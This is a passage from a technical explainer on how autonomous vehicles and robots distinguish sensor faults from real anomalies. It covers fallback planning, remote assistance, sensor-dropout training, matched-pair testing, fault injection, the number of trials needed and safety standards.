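| Plans recoveries in advance but ignores the wait | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The comparison is strong evidence that planners should allow for the wait. But the 100% doesn't mean the language model always chose well. In a separate test on text descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 called for intervention in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. It also took 19 seconds on average to answer over a network, while GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds. Both models are now old, but network delays remain. Sinha and colleagues left open what the robot should do if no answer arrives in time.

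AESOP is better suited to a strange scene than to a faulty position sensor, because the robot must know where it is to reach a recovery region. If its estimated position is wrong by 20 metres, it may plan a route that misses the landing site.

### Preparing the fallback in advance

AESOP's designers choose the recovery regions by hand, and its fallback plans don't avoid dangers such as a burning roof. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a system called FORTRESS. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, which takes about 6 seconds, and the drone stores their coordinates. Another model lists about ten kinds of danger, such as high temperature or people nearby, which takes 4 to 16 seconds.

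After an alarm, the drone no longer has to wait for these models. It compares the embedding of what is near each point on a possible route with those of the listed dangers, which takes about 0.01 seconds. A planner then finds a route in 1.3 seconds on average. In simulation, this method produced safe plans more often than a version of AESOP's fallback.

How accurately the danger check tells dangerous scene descriptions from safe ones depends on the embedding model. The table gives the check's balanced accuracy for each model.

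| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking the language model o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that their method is more accurate than asking a reasoning model on the spot. This is true of the best embedding model in each column, but no one model was best in every column. Voyage AI's embedding model averaged 0.86, close to the 0.84 of the reasoning model o3-mini, so the method's main advantage is speed.

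Their drone experiments also didn't test errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, because an external motion-capture system tracked it. Outdoors, the drone would have to rely on its own sensors to reach the roof it had chosen.

### Asking a person

A machine that can't decide may ask a remote worker. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights at once. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. The delays added to the congestion.

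Designers can underestimate this problem if they assume that cars need help independently of one another. A single event can make many cars need help at once, just as it can make duplicate sensors fail together. If each of 1,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers are busy at any moment. If a power cut makes every car ask ten questions an hour, the company needs about 83 workers.

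A power cut can also disconnect robotaxis from remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake or fire. In San Francisco, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

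Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Nobody was hit. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars' software a month earlier, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

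The Austin car was already safely stopped when it asked whether the bus's signals were active. It could have treated the reply as evidence rather than an order. Suppose the software was 90% sure the signals were active, and workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals were active would be 9 × 0.02/0.98, or a probability of about 16%. With losses like those in the table for the tyre, that probability is far too high to justify driving on. The car could have stayed put and asked a second person.

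People are more useful for tasks that the car can't do. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in its lane, a remote worker called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. A worker could check what had happened before the car moved again, whereas Cruise's taxi moved without waiting for a check.

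Remote help is least useful when the camera may be faulty. A worker who sees only that camera's images may be no better than the software at telling a dark object from dead pixels. The car would have to send the lidar and radar data too, or at least images from another camera.

### Can a policy do without diagnosis?

Some researchers train policies to work with whatever sensor inputs are available, so that the robot can act without first finding the cause of a strange reading. They randomly hide some of the inputs during training, so the policy has to learn to use the rest. This method is known as masking or sensor dropout.

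*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a walking robot trained this way. Its network receives each reading as a separate item, so engineers can remove any of them without changing the network. In simulation, the robot scored 0.97 with all its readings and 0.94 with half of them missing, where 1 is the score of the policy it learned from. A different type of network fell to 0.79. Losing joint encoders did more damage than losing foot contact sensors, which other readings can largely replace.

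Other systems show similar gains, within limits. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports on a network that detects events with eight sensors. Masked training raised its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.982 when four sensors were lost, but only from 0.543 to 0.586 when seven were lost, because a network can't recover information that no remaining sensor provides. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes an object detector for cars that kept 85% of its average precision without cameras but only 67% without lidar. A car with its detection weakened in this way might still reach the roadside, but it shouldn't continue at normal speed.

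How engineers choose which inputs to mask may also matter. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model for a real two-armed robot. They estimated how much the model relied on images, the instruction and the motor currents, and masked whichever it relied on most. In the test, all the camera images had a 10% chance of disappearing each time the robot planned its next short series of movements.

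| Training | Successes with all sensors | Successes with interrupted vision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted masking | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random masking | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted masking clearly helped with the interruptions, but it may have made precise work harder. With targeted masking, the robot never closed a zipper, while the ordinary version did in three of five trials. The poor result for random masking is harder to interpret because that version also lacked a training term that balanced the model's reliance on its inputs. Targeted masking was tested in only 30 trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

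A policy can also fill short gaps in its observations from memory. *MEMBOT* (2025) describes a network that builds a belief about the robot's situation from earlier observations and passes it to a separate policy. This works as long as the world hasn't changed much since those observations. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds, so a two-second-old view of an empty road may no longer match the road ahead.

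### Missing data and wrong data

In most of these tests, the bad sensor gave no reading. A sensor that gives a plausible but wrong reading is a different problem, because the policy gets no signal to ignore it. Masked training reduces the harm from losing a sensor, but something else has to identify which sensor to drop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot needs an additional module to detect and mask defective sensors. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a fusion experiment. Its controller trained with each of 114 sensor channels missing 30% of the time, but in operation an inspection before each run determines which channels to mask.

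Misleading data can harm a robot's performance much more than missing data. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) compared networks that steered a simulated robot around obstacles with two cameras and a lidar. Two of them, EfficientNet and MobileNet, had trained with camera and lidar data randomly missing. With both cameras off, EfficientNet still reached the goal in 45% of runs and MobileNet in 57%. With the cameras on but unfamiliar textures in the arena, both dropped to 0%. They would have done better by ignoring the cameras, but their training had not taught them when to do so. A third network, with connections copied from a fruit fly's brain, reached the goal in 58% of runs with the new textures, although it had trained without missing data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the networks is less certain than the drop to 0%.

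*M3F-UAV* (2026) describes a drone sensing system that combines the two approaches. A separate network classifies each sensor's input as normal or failed, and the main network, which was trained with missing inputs, uses only the normal ones. The system does this without identifying why an input is bad. The developers used fully blacked-out images to simulate both failed cameras and night. Dropping the image is right in both cases, but a failed camera will still need repair when daylight returns.

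Dropping a sensor may not help if the robot picks the wrong one. Similarly, Ziegler and colleagues' robot dog walked no better when they repaired the sensor with the most unusual reading.

Training on corrupted data can also teach a policy to ignore a real hazard. Suppose engineers add a false obstacle to one sensor's data in one training scene out of ten, so that the policy learns not to brake for glitches. Real obstacles that only one sensor detects occur in one scene out of 10,000. In training, an obstacle reported by a single sensor is therefore real only about 0.1% of the time, and with the losses in the first table, the best choice is to keep driving. If false obstacles on the road are as rare as real ones that only one sensor detects, the probability that the obstacle is real is 50%, and the car should brake hard.

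Neither Shikada and colleagues nor Mahzarnia and Jamshidi tested for this. They removed sensor data or changed the scenery but never added a hazard that only one sensor could detect. Engineers can reduce the risk by weighting the training scenes to match how often faults and hazards occur on the road. They need to know both rates to do that, and the rate of real hazards that only one sensor detects is especially hard to measure.

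## How can this behaviour be tested?

Testing driving software only on sensor faults, or only on real anomalies, can't show whether it can tell them apart. Suppose a company tests its software on 100 sensor faults, such as dead pixels and frozen images, and the software passes if it stops relying on the faulty sensor. Another team tests it on 100 strange but real scenes, such as a tyre in the lane, and it passes if it reacts to the sensor readings. Software could get full marks on the first test by rejecting every surprising reading, or on the second by accepting every one.

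Adding the two scores together exposes these extremes, since each program would get 100 out of 200. But a program could still score 200 if the faults and the real scenes look different. For example, if every fault is a black rectangle and every real scene contains an animal, the program only has to learn that black rectangles are faults, and it would then ignore a real black box that had fallen off a lorry.

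Matched pairs remove this shortcut. Each pair has two test cases with nearly the same sensor input, one caused by a fault and one by a real event, and the software gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The table shows expected scores on 100 pairs. The last two rows assume that success on one case in a pair doesn't depend on success on the other.

| Software | Faults handled | Real events handled | Pairs with both handled |
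|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts every surprise | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes every surprise | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Identifies the cause 90% of the time | 90 | 90 | 81 |

### What existing tests leave out

No published benchmark appears to score software this way, so the matched-pair test described here is a proposal. Some experiments come close. Keller and colleagues tested their uncertainty heads on both noisy images and changed scenes, but measured how unfamiliar each input was, not whether the robot could identify the cause. Ziegler and colleagues checked that pushing a healthy walking robot did not trigger their fault monitor, but a brief push and a constant gyroscope error produce quite different readings.

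Common practice falls short of testing whether a robot can tell faulty perception from a real anomaly. The University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations*, a guide for robot designers, recommends training a detector on data from normal operation, then testing it on both normal data and a range of anomalies, ideally all those listed in the robot's failure analysis. The guide's main example is a detector for underwater gliders, tested on seven anomalies. One illustration shows the "sensing deviations" of a glider that had lost a wing. Losing a wing changes how a glider moves, so its sensors may have been working correctly. The alarm was correct, but the test doesn't show whether the detector could tell a lost wing from a bad sensor.

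To test attribution, engineers also need a record of what caused each anomaly. *UAV-SEAD* defines a fault as a defect in a system property and an anomaly as a deviation in behaviour. A label that marks only the deviation can't show whether a sensor failed or a gust of wind hit the drone.

### How to build a matched pair

The tester starts with a real event and records every sensor's output. The most useful events are those that resemble known faults, such as an aircraft holding its altitude, which looks like a stuck altimeter.

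The tester then builds a fault that gives nearly the same reading when nothing has happened. Suppose the event changes the state from *x*₀ to *x*₁. In the measurement equation, the matching fault is

*f* = *h*(*x*₁, *e*) − *h*(*x*₀, *e*)

Adding this to the healthy reading *h*(*x*₀, *e*) gives *h*(*x*₁, *e*), the reading that the event would produce. The fault should also be plausible. A rangefinder can develop a constant offset, but a cracked lens won't produce a detailed image of a deer.

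To check the match, the tester can train a simple classifier to tell the two halves apart using only the doubtful sensor's data. An AUROC near 0.5 means they match well. A much higher figure means the fault has left a trace. That is acceptable if a real fault would leave the same trace, but not if the trace is an artefact of the editing, such as an unnaturally sharp edge around a pasted patch.

Next, the tester runs the same pair with different extra evidence, such as a second sensor, a map, or time for the robot to move and look again. Software that gives the same answer every time is probably not using this evidence.

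Some versions of the test should contain no evidence that separates a perception fault from a real anomaly. If all the inputs are the same in both halves of the test, the software has no basis for answering differently, and if it names the same cause both times, it will be wrong in one half. The correct diagnosis in both is "cannot tell". A test without such versions rewards software for always naming a cause.

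The last step is to score the action separately from the diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to the right action, as it did when Cruise's taxi finally stopped.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h with a single forward camera. In one test, a tyre 60 cm wide lies in the lane 80 metres ahead. In the other, the lane is empty, but a block of the camera's pixels has just failed. If the camera has 30 pixels per degree, the tyre appears about 13 pixels wide, so the tester makes the failed block 13 pixels wide too. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 1.1 seconds to stop before the tyre.

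| Version | If it is a tyre | If it is a fault | When the halves differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | Shape grows to 16 pixels in 0.5 s | Shape stays at 13 pixels | After about 0.5 s |
| Two cameras with the same view | Both show the shape | Only one shows it | From the first image |
| One camera, and a radar that barely detects rubber | Shape grows, radar reports nothing | Shape stays the same, radar reports nothing | After about 0.5 s |
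| One camera, with a video fault that copies a growing tyre into each image | Shape grows | Shape grows | Never |

The radar version can mislead software that decides by a vote among sensors, because the radar detects nothing in either half. The last version needs a less common fault than dead pixels, such as corrupted video software or an attacker tampering with the signal.

In the one-camera version, "cannot tell" is the right diagnosis for the first image but not after 0.5 seconds. A correct diagnosis at 0.5 seconds leaves the car 0.6 seconds to begin braking, but one at 1.5 seconds comes too late for the car to stop before the tyre.

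A tester can score the action using the losses from the earlier braking example. Braking hard for the tyre and driving on when the pixels are dead gives a total loss of 10. In the version that can't be resolved, braking hard in both halves gives 40 and slowing down to look again gives 65, so braking hard seems better.

But those totals count tyres and faults equally, because each pair contains one of each. If only 1 in 100 such shapes on the road is a real tyre, the tyre cases should be weighted 0.01 and the fault cases 0.99, and slowing down then has the lower average loss. So testers have to state how common they assume each cause is, or they will penalise software for being tuned to real roads.

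### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Share of fault cases in which the machine acts on the wrong reading |
| False rejection rate | Share of real events in which the machine discards the correct reading |
| Isolation accuracy | Share of resolvable cases in which it names the right cause |
| Time margin | Time available minus the time taken to begin a suitable action |
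| Loss | Average loss from the chosen actions, weighted by how common each case is |
| Appropriate abstention | Share of unresolvable cases in which it answers "cannot tell" |
| Recovery | Time from the end of a fault until the machine uses the sensor again |

Some of these measures can mislead when reported alone. Software that always answers "cannot tell" gets a perfect abstention score, so the tester should also report how often it gives that answer when the evidence is sufficient. A machine can recover quickly by readmitting every sensor at once, so a recovery test should include an intermittent fault that seems to clear and then returns.

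The share of cases with a positive time margin is more informative than the average margin, which can hide the cases that matter most. If a car has a second to spare in nine cases but is half a second late in the tenth and hits something, its average margin is still 0.85 seconds.

Isolation accuracy doesn't apply to a policy that outputs only movements, such as a VLA model. The tester can still compare its movements in the two halves of a pair. If the movements are the same even when the extra evidence clearly favours one cause, the policy isn't using that evidence.

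### Tools that add faults to sensor data

Fault injection means adding faults to a system or its data to see how it responds. Two early tools did this for self-driving cars. AVFI (2018) added faults to sensor inputs, neural networks and other components in a driving simulator, and DriveFI (2019) used machine learning to search for the faults that most endangered safety. Possenti and colleagues note that both tools test the driving system as a whole and don't start from a list of sensor faults.

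Their own toolkit, released in November 2026, starts from such a list. It contains 94 routines, sorted by sensor and by the origin of the fault.

| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as a cracked lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment, such as fog or dirt | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration, such as a tilted mounting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software inside the sensor, such as lost data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
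| Combinations, such as a cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The 51 routines in the hardware, calibration and software rows match ISO 26262's definition of a fault. The 34 environmental routines mostly imitate degraded viewing conditions. The remaining nine routines combine causes.

The toolkit changes recorded data from real drives. A user chooses a fault, its severity (one of four levels) and a run of consecutive images or scans to corrupt. A crack keeps the same shape throughout the run, while random disturbances change from one image to the next. For faults that develop slowly, such as an ageing laser, the severity can rise step by step. The toolkit labels each image or scan with the fault and its severity. It can also leave clean data before and after the fault, which a tester could use to measure recovery.

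Some routines use simple physics. The lidar fog routine multiplies each echo's strength by exp(−2*σr*), where *r* is the distance and *σ* measures how thick the fog is. The factor of two accounts for the light passing through the fog twice. With *σ* = 0.03 per metre, an echo from 50 metres away keeps 5% of its strength. The routine also deletes all echoes from beyond 3.912/*σ*, or 130 metres in this example.

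The toolkit supplies only the faults, so testers still have to find similar-looking real events to pair with them. The combined faults may be the best place to start. Possenti and colleagues note that an unsteady lidar scanner in fog can create shifting blind spots that are hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in a scene.

When a toolkit routine adds false points to a lidar scan, it leaves two of their data fields undefined so that researchers can find the points later. This could spoil a matched-pair test, because a neural network that receives those fields could learn to look for the undefined values and would then appear excellent at detecting faults. Testers should fill in the fields or hide them from the network.

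### Driving with broken sensors

Simulation can show what a car would do after a fault, which adding faults to recordings can't. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) present a method called FADE in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They added 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault to Baidu's Apollo software while it drove a simulated car.

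In one study, researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and first ran each scenario without the fault. They continued only with those in which the car drove safely, so that they could attribute any later violation to the fault. A search program then tried different versions of the fault, such as larger or smaller cracks. It kept the versions that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, then combined and varied them to find worse ones. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times.

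| Fault | Sensor | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | Camera | 0.2 |
| Tilted mounting | Camera | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the lens | Camera | 10.2 |
| Overexposure | Camera | 28.1 |
| Broken lens | Camera | 34.2 |
| Noise from a faulty circuit | Lidar | 51.0 |
| Lost laser beams | Lidar | 60.8 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Lidar | 87.4 |
| Tilted mounting | Lidar | 95.0 |

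Lidar faults did far more harm than camera faults. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses lidar to locate obstacles, so a tilted lidar puts them in the wrong place, while lidar data can correct for a tilted camera. A fault in the camera's colour balance was dangerous mainly at traffic lights. A reddish tint made the car stop at green lights, and a yellowish one made it drive through yellow lights.

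The search program looked for the most harmful version of each fault, and randomly chosen versions caused fewer violations, so the figures don't mean that 95% of cars with a tilted lidar would crash. The comparison between faults also depends on how severe the researchers allowed each one to become.

FADE tests the car's behaviour but not its diagnosis, and its definition of a violation can penalise good behaviour. It counts a violation if the car collides, blocks other traffic, speeds, runs a red light or fails to reach a destination that it reached without the fault. A car that noticed its broken lidar and pulled over safely would therefore commit a violation. A matched-pair test should count that safe stop as a success in the fault half. FADE also can't show whether the car would mistake a real event for a fault, because its comparison run is an ordinary drive.

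### How realistic are the faults?

Possenti and colleagues have not checked their severity levels against damaged sensors, and they describe results from the toolkit as "sensitivity evidence". If a detector's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% between "moderate" and "severe" dirt, engineers learn that dirt affects the detector, but they can't calculate a failure rate for the road because the test doesn't show how often a real lens gets that dirty.

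Tian and colleagues checked some of their simulated failures on a real car. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on the lens, tilted and moved the lidar, and shone a strong light at both sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. For each fault, they ran five rounds, each reproducing a new selection of ten failures from the simulator.

| Fault on the real car | Simulated failures that occurred again |
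|---|---|
| Paper over part of the lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Moved lidar | 80% |
| Tilted lidar | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

The simulator often predicted real failures, though about four in ten of the camera failures did not recur in reality. Because all the selected cases had already failed in simulation, the experiment can't show how many real failures the simulator would miss.

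Faults that the designers never considered are harder to test for. If the same people list the faults for both the diagnostic software and the test, a cause missing from one list will probably be missing from the other. An independent team could build some of the pairs and keep them secret until the test. Those pairs should include unfamiliar real events as well as unfamiliar faults, since ispace's simulations left out a feature of the terrain, not a rangefinder fault. Reporting the results for these pairs separately would show how much the software depends on its designers' list.

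### Replay or a simulator that responds?

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit works by replay, which means running software on a recording. Replay is inexpensive, uses real sensor data, and can test whether the software identifies the right cause in time. But the recording doesn't respond to the software's decisions. If the software brakes for the tyre, the recording still shows the car approaching it at 100 km/h. The software's motion model would then predict a slower approach than the camera shows, creating a new residual that no fault or real event caused. Replay also can't test a robot that turns its camera to find out more, unless someone recorded that view.

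In a closed-loop test such as FADE, the simulator responds to the car's actions, so testers can measure the loss from each action and whether the car recovers. However, simulated images and physics are approximations, so software may do better or worse than it would on a road. A sensible plan is to test attribution on many recorded pairs, run a large selection of them in closed loop, and repeat a few on a real machine. The real-machine tests should include cases that the software handled well in simulation, because those can reveal failures that did not appear there.

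### How many trials are enough?

Suppose software makes an error with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, the tester can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest error rate that remains possible is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
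|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ziegler and colleagues' 64 runs without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The 5.7% given earlier for these runs comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious. To show that errors occur in fewer than one trial in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 in total if one error occurs.

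Even one error in 1,000 surprising readings may be too many. If a car gets such a reading every 100 km, a fleet that drives a million km a day makes ten errors a day.

Measuring false acceptance and false rejection takes 3,000 separate trials each, or 3,000 matched pairs. Testing four versions of each pair takes 24,000 runs. If each run lasts 10 seconds, a simulator running in real time would finish in about 67 hours. On a test track, at five minutes a run, the same test would take 2,000 hours.

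The trials also have to be independent. A tester could reach 3,000 trials by replaying 100 scenes with 30 noise patterns each, but software that fails on one version of a scene will often fail on the others. If the correlation between results from the same scene is 0.5, the effective number of trials is 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194. The highest plausible error rate is then about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Adding scenes would help much more than adding noise patterns.

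Comparing two programs can take far fewer trials, because both can run on the same pairs. Suppose they differ on only 15 independent pairs, and the new program is right on 12 of them. If the programs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This is fair evidence that the new program is better, but it gives little information about how often either one fails.

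### What standards and regulations require

Under ISO 26262, developers have to show that a vehicle's safety mechanisms detect or control dangerous faults in its electronics. The standard calls the share of hardware failures covered this way "diagnostic coverage", and Possenti and colleagues describe fault injection as a common way to demonstrate it. Like the fault half of a matched pair, diagnostic coverage doesn't measure whether a monitor accepts accurate readings of real anomalies. A monitor that rejected every surprising reading could score very well, so developers have to measure false rejection separately.

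ISO 21448 covers real anomalies more fully than ISO 26262 does. It requires developers to look for circumstances in which a limitation of the sensors or software becomes hazardous, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An unusual scene that the software mistakes for a fault would belong in that analysis. Possenti and colleagues' November 2026 paper still refers to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Because the work is divided between the two standards, it is easy to test faults and unusual scenes separately, although developers can also combine them.

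UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. Developers choose most of the tests, and the standard sets no pass mark for telling faults from real events.

United Nations rules already cover a narrower kind of automation. Regulation No. 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations. An active system must "manage all situations including failures", according to a copy of the regulation published by MarkLines. The regulation also requires self-checks, such as confirming that the system has detected an object at its declared range at least once since the car started. This check would reveal a sensor that never worked properly, but not a camera that froze after the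 check was passed.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two versions are global technical regulation No. 26, which countries write into their own law, and Regulation No. 185, under which participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 was not in force in early December 2026, because the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027.

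*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) says manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring of cars in service and recorded driving data. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the goal is for the vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks.

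The draft guidance covers normal, critical and failure situations. A European Commission proposal for that guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an assessor take test scenarios from the manufacturer's safety case and run them on a simulator, including scenarios outside the conditions the car is designed for. An assessor could ask for matched pairs, but would have less reason to if the safety case didn't cover real events that look like faults.

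Another Commission proposal, on tests of how a car falls back to a safe state, would encourage manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number, but it removes a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. A manufacturer might then justify 64 successful tests by the variety of the scenarios, even though 64 tests can't show that failures are rare. In October 2026, regulators were still listing issues for a second phase of work on both versions of the rules.
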